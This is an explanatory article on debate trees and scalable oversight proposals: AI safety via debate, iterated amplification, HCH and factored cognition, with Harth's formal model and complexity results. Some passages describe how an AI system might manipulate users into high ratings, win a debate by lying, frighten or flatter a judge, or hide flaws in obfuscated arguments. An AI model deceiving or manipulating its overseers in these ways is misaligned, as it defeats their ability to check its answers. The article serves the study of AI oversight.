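# Debate trees and hierarchical explanation: justifying a claim by breaking it into easier sub-claims

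## Why check a claim in pieces

A debate tree justifies a claim that is too hard to check all at once. Someone breaks the claim into simpler claims that together imply it, then keeps breaking down any that are still too hard until a person can check every claim at the bottom directly. Rafael Harth introduced the term in 2020 while analysing two proposals for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Outside AI, a mathematician who proves a theorem from several smaller results builds something close to a debate tree, and so does a parent who answers a child's repeated "why?"

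### A multiplication in five pieces

Few people can tell at a glance whether 987 × 123 = 121,401. Most can check these four claims, with a pencil if need be:

- 987 × 100 = 98,700
- 987 × 20 = 19,740
- 987 × 3 = 2,961
- 98,700 + 19,740 + 2,961 = 121,401

These four claims are sub-claims, which are claims offered in support of another claim. A fifth connects them to the original by stating that the three products add up to 987 × 123, since 123 is 100 + 20 + 3. Anyone who accepts all five has to accept the answer, and a person can check any one of them without looking at the other four.

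The same method works on a sub-claim that is still too hard to check. Someone who finds 987 × 20 too hard can first check that 987 × 2 = 1,974, and then that 10 × 1,974 = 19,740. The list of sub-claims now has a second level under one of its items, and "tree" here just means a list with levels like this.

Suppose one person answers 121,501 because they worked out 987 × 3 as 3,061. A second person who spots the mistake can point to that line, and a third can settle the dispute by working out 987 × 3, without looking at the rest. The third person has refuted only the justification, not the answer, because people sometimes reach true conclusions by bad arithmetic.

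Suppose instead that the answer is right, and that the second person, who is good at arithmetic and wants to win, challenges 987 × 3 = 2,961. The third person works it out and finds it true. That check is also evidence for the other four pieces, because a capable critic would have challenged a false piece if there had been one. If the second person were careless, the check would be evidence only for that product.

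### Work that nobody can check whole

Anyone could check that multiplication from end to end in a few minutes. Checking in pieces matters when the full justification is too long or too hard for the person judging it. For example, someone supervising an AI system that writes long proofs or programs may have to decide whether to accept a proof that runs to hundreds of pages or depends on a field they never studied.

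The difficulty starts earlier, when developers train the system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the source of their training signal, the feedback a system learns from. A program can supply the signal for Go by checking who won, and a person can supply it for labelling pictures. The paper describes other tasks as "beyond human scale", such as economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks or understand them well enough to grade an attempt. Developers could in principle wait for results, but a policy's effect on economic growth takes years to show, which is far too long for training. They could instead train on something easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that optimizes hard for that measure may learn to manipulate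 users into giving high ratings.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) divides the same difficulty into levels. People can do some tasks, and a system can learn these by imitation. There are other tasks that people cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. At the next level, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might itself be wrong, in which case somebody has to criticise the criticism, and so on.

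The game of Go gives some reason to think that breaking a claim into sub-claims can eventually reach one a person can check. An amateur cannot judge an individual move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human. But the amateur can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the score can be counted without special skill. Most questions have no final score to count, so a proposal for supervising AI has to find some other point at which a person can take over the checking.

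### Letting two systems argue

Irving and colleagues propose putting the reply and counter-reply into words, a method they call debate. Two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side wins exactly when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

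"AI safety via debate" uses the example question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would pick Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate should not stop just because the judge feels certain, since a judge who had forgotten about the passport would have felt sure after the first two answers.

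The full reason for the right answer includes every point about every destination and every reply to those points, which is far too much to show anyone. A debate follows a single line of argument through all this, and the debaters may not switch to another. Suppose Alice proposes Alaska and her opponent replies with Bali. If Alice then says "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues have in mind opponents who, after long training, give their best arguments from the start. The rule would seem perverse to friends planning a trip, who want to learn from each other as they talk. Irving and colleagues also think that most long arguments are long only because they cover many side issues, so a debate that follows one issue at a time can stay short.

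Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, a plain-language introduction to the field, turns this into two instructions for the judge. If one debater attacks a particular step and the other changes the subject, the one who changed the subject loses immediately. Whoever is right about the last disputed step wins the entire debate. Harth defends the second instruction with the reasoning from the multiplication. An argument that survives at one step might fail at another, but the critic was free to attack any step, chose this one, and failed to refute it.

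Debate depends on the critic, because one side's victory in a transcript is evidence for its answer only if the other side raised all the relevant criticisms. Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI by having people play the debaters, made this point in a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Irving and colleagues base their argument on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether it holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

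The human in a debate therefore only has to judge, while the debaters find the sub-claims and choose which one to dispute. Even the judging need not take much human time, because developers can train another model to predict the human's verdicts and let it decide most debates. The debates are also mainly used for training. Once training has made honest answers the winning strategy, developers can ask the system a question and take its first answer without running a debate.

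### Letting a person delegate

In iterated amplification, a proposal by Paul Christiano, the human breaks up the problem. Christiano and colleagues describe a person who receives a question, thinks of a useful sub-question, and gets an answer to it from the current version of an AI model. After a few rounds, the person combines the model's answers into an answer to the original question. The model is then trained to predict what this team of one human and several copies of the model would have answered.

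At first the model's replies are random, but the person can answer some easy questions unaided, and the model learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for the model, and the model learns those answers too. At each stage the person and model together do a little better than the model alone, and the model then learns to match them. The person does not need to see all the material. To answer a question such as "What are the largest risks when implementing this design?" about a hundred-page design document, the person might look at small parts as needed and leave the rest to sub-questions.

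This scheme has no outside measure of a good answer. Whether an answer counts as good depends on how the person chooses sub-questions and weighs the replies, which often involves value judgements. This is harder for the person than judging a debate. The finished model also answers in one step, so its user gets no tree of reasoning to read, and the way it reaches the answer may not resemble any of the decompositions from training.

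Christiano had already described the ideal behind this scheme in 2016 under the name HCH, a recursive abbreviation for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person with a question and limited time can pass sub-questions to copies of themselves, who can pass sub-questions to further copies, without end. Barnes illustrated it to Filan with the vacation example again. One copy looks up flight prices, another looks up climates, a third looks up travel restrictions, and the original person combines the findings. Nobody could run such a process, but it is the ideal that iterated amplification tries to approximate. Harth notes that an endless tree of people could play perfect chess by giving every possible next move to a separate copy, while a model trained to approximate this tree cannot, because it has to find shortcuts and chess may not offer enough of them.

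Both debate and amplification assume that hard thinking can be divided into small pieces. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied that assumption. The home page of its project, *Factored Cognition*, uses the term for ways of dividing learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", and illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, a person can answer many questions, but probably not one about a branch of physics they have never heard of. The thought experiment then gives that person 100 assistants. Each is an equally able copy who also has 15 minutes to think, but runs so fast that the reply is immediate. Each assistant also gets 100 assistants. This second layer alone supplies 10,000 copies thinking for 15 minutes each, or 2,500 hours in total. Ought wanted to know which tasks the person still could not do.

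Andreas Stuhlmüller described how people might try this in practice in a talk that Ought (2018) published as a transcript. Each participant opens a workspace containing one question, where they can write notes, ask sub-questions or reply before leaving. Each sub-question goes to a different person, who sees only that question and the answers to any further sub-questions. If the material is too long to type out, such as a novel, participants pass along a reference to it and open only the parts they want. Stuhlmüller suggested that multiplying two numbers is perhaps the easiest nontrivial case. A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook looked much harder, because a reader would normally have learned concepts and habits from weeks of earlier exercises, and participants don't have that much time.

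A participant in factored cognition has to do useful work on one part of a problem without knowing the rest, and someone in the tree has to decide how to divide it. Stuhlmüller described factored cognition as a research question about whether and how complex thinking can be broken into small, meaningful pieces. Even if it can, Stuhlmüller cautioned, developers would still need a method for using this to train trustworthy AI systems, and iterated amplification is one candidate.

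### The tree as an object of its own

In *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth (2020) contrasts Ought's mainly experimental work with an approach through "math and epistemic rationality". Epistemic rationality is the study of how to form accurate beliefs. Working alone, Harth then wrote the sequence *Factored Cognition*, which first builds and explores a mathematical model, then examines whether the human's share of the work stays manageable as the problems get harder.

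The term "debate tree" comes from the mathematical part. Harth imagined a strict version of debate in which the first debater explains a claim using sub-claims, the second picks one to challenge, and the first then explains that one in the same way. If the first debater has to prepare explanations in advance for every challenge the second might choose, the complete plan is the debate tree. An actual debate follows one path through the tree, from the original claim down to a claim that the judge checks.

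Irving and colleagues had used the image of a tree more loosely, to cover all the points and counterpoints from both sides that bear on a question. Harth's tree is narrower and contains only one side's explanation of one answer. Barnes gave Filan nearly the same picture a few months later, in which one debater has a tree in mind and the other searches it for a flawed claim at the bottom.

People can use the tree to convince a judge that a claim is true or to help a reader understand why it is true. In the multiplication, a judge who sees a determined critic challenge 987 × 3 = 2,961, and who finds that line correct, has good reason to accept 121,401, but may not know how the three products relate to 123. A reader who wants to understand the result has to go through all five pieces, especially the fifth, which explains why we add the three products. The size of the tree therefore matters to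 the reader but not to the judge, who has to follow only one path through it.

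## How a debate tree is built

These trees are based on a strict version of debate that Harth calls Ideal Debate. Each time the second debater points to a claim, the first debater either supports it with a new list of sub-claims or ends the debate. A human judge then tries to verify only the last claim the second debater pointed to. If the judge succeeds, the first debater wins. The first debater must end the debate eventually.

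Both debaters are as capable as possible, which Harth takes to mean that they can search through every way of supporting a claim. The judge is an ordinary person. A judge who ends up 80% confident has not verified the claim, so the second debater wins. Harth starts with an honest first debater, who asserts only true things and so can lose only if the judge cannot verify one of them.

### Statements and explanations

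Each item on the lists is a statement, which is a claim together with the context that gives it meaning. A judge who reads only "now we have y = a · b" cannot check it, because the letters were defined earlier in the debate. The length of a sentence is therefore a poor guide to how much the judge has to take in. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe rules they developed for debates between people at OpenAI in late 2019. Under these rules, the judge concentrates on the last round but may read earlier rounds to find out what its claims mean.

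Harth argues that the judge still doesn't have to see the whole argument, because the first debater can leave out most of the work behind a concept. In a long proof, they might say that a function with two useful properties exists. If the second debater accepts this and challenges something else, the first debater never has to show how to construct the function, which could have taken pages. Harth also assumes that words keep the same meaning throughout a debate, which is not always true when people debate.

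An explanation of a statement s is a list of statements s₁, …, sₙ followed by the implication statement, "s₁, …, sₙ imply s". In the multiplication of 987 × 123, the implication statement is the fifth piece. Because it is on the list, anyone who disputes s has to dispute at least one statement on the list.

Harth keeps on the list the implication that the sub-claims support the answer. Harth thinks it would be a mistake to give the second debater a special move for denying it, because there is no sharp line between facts and implications. For example, "There are infinitely many primes" sounds like a plain fact, but it follows from the axioms of set theory, so a debate about it is technically a debate about what implies what. Barnes and colleagues did use something similar to a special move, letting debaters object either to particular claims or to the overall structure of an argument.

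In practice the two sets of rules are more similar than they sound, since an objection to an argument's structure could also become the topic of the next round at OpenAI. Harth's version has the advantage of being simpler, because the second debater needs only one kind of move and every item the judge might face is of the same kind.

Lewis Carroll described a puzzle about justifying a conclusion from premises in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise still won't accept the conclusion without a fourth premise, that the first three together imply it. Months later Achilles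 has written down a thousand and one steps, with "several millions more to come".

An explanation in Harth's sense already contains the premise that Achilles added, and Harth does not require another. No further premise is needed because the second debater can only point to a member of the list, and the judge only has to verify that member. Neither of them can accept the whole list and still refuse the conclusion. The second debater can challenge the implication statement, and the first debater may then explain it with a new list that has its own implication statement. This cannot continue forever, because the first debater has to stop at some point. The game therefore needs a judge who can sometimes see that one thing follows from another.

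### Difficulty and the Cognition Space

Each statement has a difficulty, a positive number that measures how hard it is for a particular person to verify that the statement is true. A statement can be easy to understand but hard to verify. For example, anyone who knows what a prime number is can understand the claim that, given any finite set of primes, one can construct a prime outside the set. But they may have no idea whether it is true, so its difficulty for them is high.

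The scale is arbitrary, so Harth sets the greatest difficulty the person can manage to 1. If someone's limit were 40 on another scale, we would divide all their difficulties by 40. Harth uses these numbers to reason about trees and does not suggest measuring them.

Harth calls the pair (S, d) a Cognition Space. S is the set of everything a given person would count as a statement, and the function d gives each statement its difficulty for that person. S includes the implication statements, so the Cognition Space also determines which explanations are available. Every true implication statement that ends in "imply s" gives one explanation of s.

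A claim may have many possible explanations. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, for example, and each explains the claim in a different way. A given judge will find some of these proofs easy and others impossible to follow. A number theorist can verify the claim without any explanation, while someone who has never used algebra may find even a short proof too hard.

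### A tree for the primes

Suppose the judge knows what primes are but has never seen a proof that there are infinitely many. The first debater can use Euclid's argument. The first explanation has only two members:

- (1) Every finite list of primes leaves out at least one prime.
- (2) Implication: (1) implies that there are infinitely many primes.

Most of the work is in (1). The first debater takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them all together and adds 1. Call the result N. If the list is 2, 3 and 5, then N is 31. The explanation of (1) is:

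- (1.1) Some prime divides N.
- (1.2) No prime on the list divides N.
- (1.3) Implication: (1.1) and (1.2) imply that the list leaves out at least one prime.

From here on, the list and the definition of N are part of the context. It is tempting to think that N is always prime, but it need not be. If the list is 2 and 7, then N is 15, and the argument turns up the missing primes 3 and 5. This is why (1.1) claims only that some prime divides N. A judge may not remember why that has to be true, so the first debater prepares an explanation of (1.1):

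- (1.1.1) N has a smallest divisor greater than 1. Call it d.
- (1.1.2) Every divisor of d also divides N.
- (1.1.3) Implication: (1.1.1) and (1.1.2) imply that d is a prime that divides N.

When N is 15, d is 3. To verify (1.1.3), the judge has to see that if d had a divisor between 1 and itself, that number would also divide N, so d would not be the smallest such divisor. This implication statement is probably the hardest step in the tree.

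The explanation of (1.2) uses the fact that N − 1 is the product of all the primes on the list:

- (1.2.1) Every prime on the list divides N − 1.
- (1.2.2) No prime divides both N − 1 and N.
- (1.2.3) Implication: (1.2.1) and (1.2.2) imply that no prime on the list divides N.

The judge can verify (1.2.2) by noticing that the multiples of a prime are always at least 2 apart.

That leaves (2), the step from "there is always another one" to "there are infinitely many". The second debater might well challenge it, so the first debater prepares an explanation here too:

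- (2.1) If there were only finitely many primes, some finite list would contain them all.
- (2.2) If every finite list of primes leaves one out, then no finite list contains them all.
- (2.3) Implication: (2.1) and (2.2) imply (2).

So (2) is an implication statement with its own explanation, which ends in another implication statement. The first debater has now prepared explanations for five statements: the original answer, (1), (2), (1.1) and (1.2). If the second debater points to any of the other ten, the first debater will end the debate and let the judge decide. A judge who could not assess (1.1.3) would need a larger tree.

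### Conditions, leaves and paths

Formally, a debate tree consists of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a list of statements, and each arrow goes from one list to another that explains a statement in the first. The tree for the primes has six nodes (the answer on its own and the five explanations) and five arrows. Harth could have made each statement a separate node, which would work the same way, but thinks whole lists make the later arguments simpler.

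Harth sets three conditions:

- The tree has a single root, which contains only the answer, and there is exactly one route from the root to any other node.
- Every arrow leads to an explanation of a statement in the node where the arrow starts.
- No statement has more than one explanation in the tree.

The last condition means only that the first debater has to settle on one explanation, even for a claim with at least 200 proofs, because they can give only one in the game.

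The conditions don't require every statement to have an explanation. A statement without one is a leaf, and if the second debater points to it, the first debater ends the debate. A leaf here is a single statement, whereas in graph theory it is normally a node with no arrows leaving it. One list can therefore contain both leaves and statements that the first debater will explain further. In the explanation of (1), for example, (1.3) is a leaf, but (1.1) and (1.2) are not. An answer without any explanation also counts as a debate tree, and the first debater would choose that tree for an answer the judge can already verify.

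A path runs from the root to one leaf. Once the first debater has fixed the tree, the second debater can choose any path through it without the first debater's help. Suppose the second debater points to (1), then (1.2), then (1.2.2). The judge has to decide whether a prime can divide both N − 1 and N. The judge does not have to work out why N has a prime divisor, or why there must be infinitely many primes if every list leaves one out.

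The difficulty of a path is the difficulty of its leaf, because the leaf is all the judge has to verify.

### Choosing between two trees

An honest first debater makes only true statements, so the second debater's best hope is to find one that the judge cannot verify, and they will choose the hardest leaf in the tree. The first debater knows this and looks for the tree whose hardest leaf is as easy as possible. This is the tree T with the smallest difficulty d(T) = max d(ℓ), where ℓ runs over the leaves of T. A tree works for a judge if d(T) is at most 1.

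Here is an example with made-up numbers. A claim has difficulty 5, far beyond the judge, and there are two ways to explain it. The short explanation has two sub-claims of difficulty 0.6 and 0.8, with an implication statement of 1.4. The long explanation has sub-claims of 0.9 and 2, with an implication statement of 0.5. The sub-claim of difficulty 2 has an explanation of its own, with members of 0.7 and 0.4 and an implication statement of 0.8. If there are no other explanations, the first debater has four possible trees:

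| What the first debater will explain | Leaves | Hardest leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| The claim, using the short explanation | 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 | 1.4 |
| The claim, using the long explanation | 0.9, 2, 0.5 | 2 |
| The claim, using the long explanation, then the sub-claim of difficulty 2 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.9 |

Only the last tree works for this judge. The short explanation fails because the judge cannot see why its sub-claims imply the claim, even though both sub-claims are easy and it needs no second level. The second debater will challenge that implication, and the first debater will lose even though everything they said was true. If implication statements were not on the list, or if nobody could challenge them, the short explanation would have seemed fine.

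The leaves of the tree that works have a higher total difficulty than those of the short tree (3.3 versus 2.8), but this does not matter because the judge verifies only one leaf. The long explanation also contains a sub-claim of difficulty 2, which does no harm because the judge never has to verify it directly. If the second debater points to it, the first debater explains it, and the hardest statement the judge can then face is the implication statement, at 0.8.

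The short explanation, without the extra level, might still work for a judge who found the same implication easier, say at 0.9. It could also work for this judge if the first debater had a good enough explanation of the implication, as (2.1) to (2.3) explain (2) in the proof about primes.

### Two repairs to the definition

Harth's formal definition is not quite right in two places. First, Harth defines a path as a series of nodes that starts at the root and follows the arrows, together with a final statement taken from the last node. The formula doesn't require the final statement to be a leaf. Read literally, it allows a path to stop at a statement that the first debater was going to explain, or even at the root.

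This matters because a tree is as difficult as its hardest path. If a path can stop at the root, no tree can be easier than its root claim. All four trees in the example would have difficulty 5, and explaining a claim could never make it easy enough for a judge. Harth's theorem about which claims a debate can establish would then be false whenever an explanation would have helped. Harth clearly did not intend this, because in the post the first debater ends the debate at statements that have no explanation. Requiring that the final statement of a path has no explanation in the tree fixes the problem.

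The second problem is that Harth defines the nodes as a set of lists. A set cannot contain the same thing twice, so the same explanation cannot appear in two places in the tree. But a first debater may need to repeat an explanation. For example, a common version of Euclid's proof has separate cases for N prime and N not prime. If N is prime, then N itself is missing from the list, because no prime on the list divides N. If N is not prime, some smaller prime divides it, and that prime is missing for the same reason. The debater therefore needs (1.2) in both cases, and would naturally explain it the same way each time.

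The literal definition does not allow this. If the explanation of (1.2) is a single node, arrows lead to it from both cases, so there are two routes to it from the root and the result is not a tree. The debater cannot use a different explanation in the second case, because no statement may have more than one. They could leave (1.2) unexplained there, but then it would be a leaf and might be too hard for the judge. Harth clearly means to allow this repetition, and says that a debate tree can explain something in more than one place.

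The fix is to treat a node as a place in the tree where a list occurs, so the same list can occur in several places. The rule against multiple explanations then applies separately to each occurrence of a statement. With both changes, the root contains only the answer, and every other node contains an explanation of one statement in the node above it. Occurrences with no explanation are the leaves, and every path ends at one of them.

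## Which claims a debate tree can establish

In Ideal Debate, an honest first debater wins only if they have a tree whose every leaf the judge can verify. Only some true claims have such a tree. Harth proved a theorem that describes these claims without referring to either debater, which is surprising for a game between two opponents.

### Working backwards from the last move

In the previous section, we chose between trees by comparing their hardest leaves. The first debater can make the same choice one move at a time, starting at the bottom of the tree and working up.

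In the made-up example, if the debate ended at the sub-claim of difficulty 2, the judge would face that difficulty. Explaining the sub-claim lowers the worst case there to 0.8, so the hardest member of the long explanation now has a difficulty of 0.9, compared with 1.4 for the short explanation and 5 for no explanation.

Since both methods pick the same tree, the first debater loses nothing by fixing a complete plan before the game starts. If both sides play as well as possible, the difficulty of the statement the judge faces is

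min ( max d(ℓ) )

The minimum is over all debate trees T with the answer at the root, and the maximum is over the leaves ℓ of T. The honest first debater wins if the resulting number is at most 1. Harth's hypothesis about Ideal Debate is that, for some particular judge, this number is at most 1 for every question in some chosen set.

### From checkable to explainable

We can also start from D₀, the set of true statements that the judge can verify directly. D₁ contains everything in D₀, plus every statement that has an explanation whose members are all in D₀. D₂ adds the statements that have an explanation whose members are all in D₁, and so on. Harth writes D for the union of these sets.

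Suppose a judge can verify the ten leaves in the tree for the primes, but none of the five statements above them. The leaves are in D₀. Statements (1.1), (1.2) and (2) are in D₁, because their explanations consist entirely of leaves. Statement (1) is in D₂, because its explanation uses (1.1) and (1.2). The claim that there are infinitely many primes is in D₃.

Harth's theorem is that an honest first debater can win Ideal Debate with an answer exactly when that answer is in D. The proof shows the slightly stronger result that, for every k, a statement is in Dₖ exactly when it has a tree with at most k levels of explanation in which the judge can verify every leaf.

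When k is 0, the tree contains only the claim itself. That tree works if the judge can verify the claim directly, which is also the definition of being in D₀.

Now suppose the result is true for some k, and take a statement in Dₖ₊₁ but not in Dₖ. It has an explanation whose members are all in Dₖ, so each member has a working tree with at most k levels. We put the explanation under the statement and attach each member's tree below that member. Every leaf of the combined tree was a leaf of one of the smaller trees, so the judge can verify it. The combined tree has at most k + 1 levels.

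In the other direction, suppose a statement has a working tree with at most k + 1 levels. If the statement has no explanation in the tree, it is in D₀. Otherwise, each member of the list directly below it, together with everything under that member, forms a smaller working tree with at most k levels. All the members are therefore in Dₖ, so the original statement is in Dₖ₊₁. Repeating this step for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on completes the proof.

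The combined tree may explain the same statement differently in two places. Harth's definition, read literally, doesn't allow this, so the proof needs the repair from the previous section. The proof also requires every tree to be finite. Otherwise, the first debater could explain a by b and b by a forever, and the judge would never have anything to check.

### Claims outside the set

The theorem does not determine how big D is. If a judge can never verify an implication statement, like Carroll's Tortoise, every explanation has at least one member outside D₀, so D₁ equals D₀ and the sets never grow. A judge who can follow many small inferences may have a far larger D, but Harth does not estimate its size for any real person.

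Harth contrasts Ideal Debate with HCH, which can fail on a question even if an easy explanation exists, because the people in the tree have to find it. In Ideal Debate, the all-powerful first debater will always find it.

The theorem also allows any number of levels, whereas a real debate has to end after some number of turns. Irving and colleagues suggest letting debaters admit ignorance, provided they can justify it. Without that condition, a debater could claim ignorance on every question, and debate would be useless. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice can say that the game will take too long to settle, then play to delay the result while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice was wrong to claim ignorance.

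### One leaf in a million

Suppose every explanation has ten statements, counting the implication statement, and the first debater explains every statement for six levels. A judge who spent a minute on each of the 10⁶ leaves, working eight hours a day, would need more than 2,000 days to check them all. In a debate, the judge sees at most six lists, or 60 statements, and has to verify only one statement.

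A judge who checked one leaf at random would miss a single false leaf 999,999 times out of a million. Checking one leaf is enough only if the second debater can find a false leaf when there is one, and the first debater has an explanation ready for any of 111,111 statements.

### Debate and polynomial space

Irving and colleagues had already used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to ask how much more a limited judge can decide with the help of two debaters. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

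Without debaters, such programs can solve the problems in a class called P. If one debater can supply a solution for the program to check, such as a completed sudoku, the class is NP. With two debaters and a number of turns that may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

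Here is a small example, in which x, y and z can each be 0 or 1:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x = 1 or y = 1) and z ≠ y

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice wants to show that the formula is true, so she chooses x and z, while Bob chooses y. If Alice starts with x = 0, Bob replies y = 0 and the first condition fails. If she starts with x = 1, the first condition holds whatever Bob chooses, and after he chooses y she can choose the opposite value for z. So the formula is true, and Alice wins if she plays well. The judge only has to check one set of values, such as x = 1, y = 0, z = 1.

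A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of values, but the judge checks only one. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a formula with polynomially many variables, so debate can solve all of them. Debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can find the best play by trying one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory.

Harth's condition has the same structure. An answer has a working tree if there is an explanation for which, whichever member the second debater chooses, that member has a further explanation, and so on until the judge can verify the statement. But Harth's trees can be any depth, while the PSPACE result allows only polynomially many turns.

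Irving and colleagues also give an example that looks more like an argument. Alice states how many primes there are in some range, then splits the range in half and gives a count for each half. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and they continue until a single number is left. For example, there are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven:

| Range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob's choice |
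|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up at each step, then checks whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. If the range had 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the debate would need only 100 such steps.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge must read, in the question and the debate together. In its main method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the result Alice gave there, and the two values it came from. For a computation with m operations, this takes at most log₂ m + 3 bits.

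So debate can solve any problem in PSPACE with a number of readings that grows only logarithmically with n, the length of the question. For most problems it cannot do much better. The judge always reads the same place first, then one of two places depending on the first bit, then one of four, and so on. With ℓ readings, there are at most 2^ℓ − 1 places the judge could look. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, 2^ℓ must be larger than n, so ℓ must be larger than log₂ n.

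Brown-Cohen and colleagues give around 20 readings for a question a million bits long. That is roughly log₂ of a million, but the upper bound also depends on the length of the computation. For a computation of a trillion operations, the bound would still be only 43. A person judging an argument in words would need more than 43 bits just to understand the disputed sentence, so the result is better evidence of how the work grows than of how many minutes it would take.

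Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy. The judge in their theorem is a program that makes no mistakes, and it can be a different program for each problem. Developers who want to supervise AI with debate have to rely on the human judges available to them.

### When the first debater lies

The discussion so far has assumed that the first debater tells the truth. Harth's theorem shows when an honest debater can win, but a debater that can also win by lying may have no reason to be honest.

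Alice's mistake about the primes shows why lying is difficult. Her total was wrong, so at least one of the two smaller counts had to be wrong, and Bob could point to it. Harth assumes that every explanation of a false claim likewise contains at least one false sub-claim. This is a modest assumption if "imply" has its strict meaning, because a claim implied by true sub-claims must also be true.

When the answer is false, the second debater can therefore always point to a false statement in its explanation. If the first debater explains that statement, the new explanation also contains a false statement, and so on down the tree. Whenever the first debater ends the debate, the judge is looking at a false statement. In the tree with a million leaves, the second debater only has to find a false statement among ten, six times in a row.

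The liar can win only if the judge accepts a false leaf. Harth had two conflicting intuitions about whether the judge would. A careful judge accepts only simple statements that are clearly true, and it sounds extremely hard to find a false statement that looks simple and clearly true. But the first debater may be far more intelligent than the judge, and it chose every word the judge reads.

### Where real debates differ

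A commenter on Harth's post objected that the judge has to be very strict about whether a statement is completely true, which seems hard outside formal mathematics. Suppose a tree has 100 leaves and the judge thinks each is 99% likely to be true. If the judge's estimates are accurate, we should expect about one leaf to be false. The second debater points to it, but it looks as likely to the judge as the other leaves, so a judge who accepts claims at 99% will accept it.

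Harth's judge would have to be stricter, since the second debater wins unless the judge is very confident. This blocks more false answers, but it also shrinks D, which may then exclude many useful claims about politics or medicine. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. For example, "This evidence makes rain 70% likely" can be true even if it stays dry. But people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and Irving and colleagues want experiments before anyone relies on this approach.

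A debate tree doesn't solve every case. Suppose Alice reports the result of a simulation that includes 1,000 fair coin tosses and claims that every toss came up heads. The whole sequence is extremely unlikely, but any particular toss could have been heads, so Bob has no single step to challenge. He could object to the overall pattern, but Irving and colleagues doubt that a liar's choices would always leave such an obvious one, and they leave the problem open.

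An ambiguous word can also make every step of a bad argument look correct. A first debater might argue that a bridge is safe because it passed inspection and all bridges that pass inspection are safe. The argument fails if "safe" means "safe for cars" in the premise and "safe for heavy lorries" in the conclusion. The premise is false if "safe" has the second meaning throughout, but a judge who looks at each sentence separately might miss the change in meaning. Harth's answer is cross-examination, in which the second debater can ask what a word means and hold the first debater to the reply.

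A judge can follow some arguments without knowing what their terms mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree only about whether the free functor is unique. The judge can see that its uniqueness follows from the agreed claims without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues still expect readers to feel uneasy, because a debater might sneak in a step that only looks logical.

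Harth worries more about manipulation. In Ideal Debate, the first debater can write whatever it likes, while the second can only point. If the first debater uses its explanations to frighten or flatter the judge, the second cannot warn them. Harth strongly suspects that following the rules literally would end in disaster. The judge would at least need the power to stop the debate early, and the second debater would need a way to report manipulation. Irving and colleagues propose keeping statements short, so that manipulation would take several turns and the opponent could expose it. Each of these changes relaxes the rules, and the proof about false claims applies only to the strict version. Harth would stay as close to that version as possible.

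Real debaters also overlook explanations and flaws. In the made-up example, a first debater who found only the short explanation would lose despite having a true answer, unless the second debater failed to notice that the implication statement, at difficulty 1.4, was too hard for the judge and pointed to the sub-claim of difficulty 0.6 instead. Harth did not know whether such failures would balance out. Even if they did in the number of wins, the verdicts would not become reliable, because a second debater who misses hard statements may also miss false ones.

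*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original debate framework assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists what debate would still need to provide a sound training signal, including good human input, guarantees that training explores enough strategies, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can feasibly locate.

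### Does debate need a tree at all?

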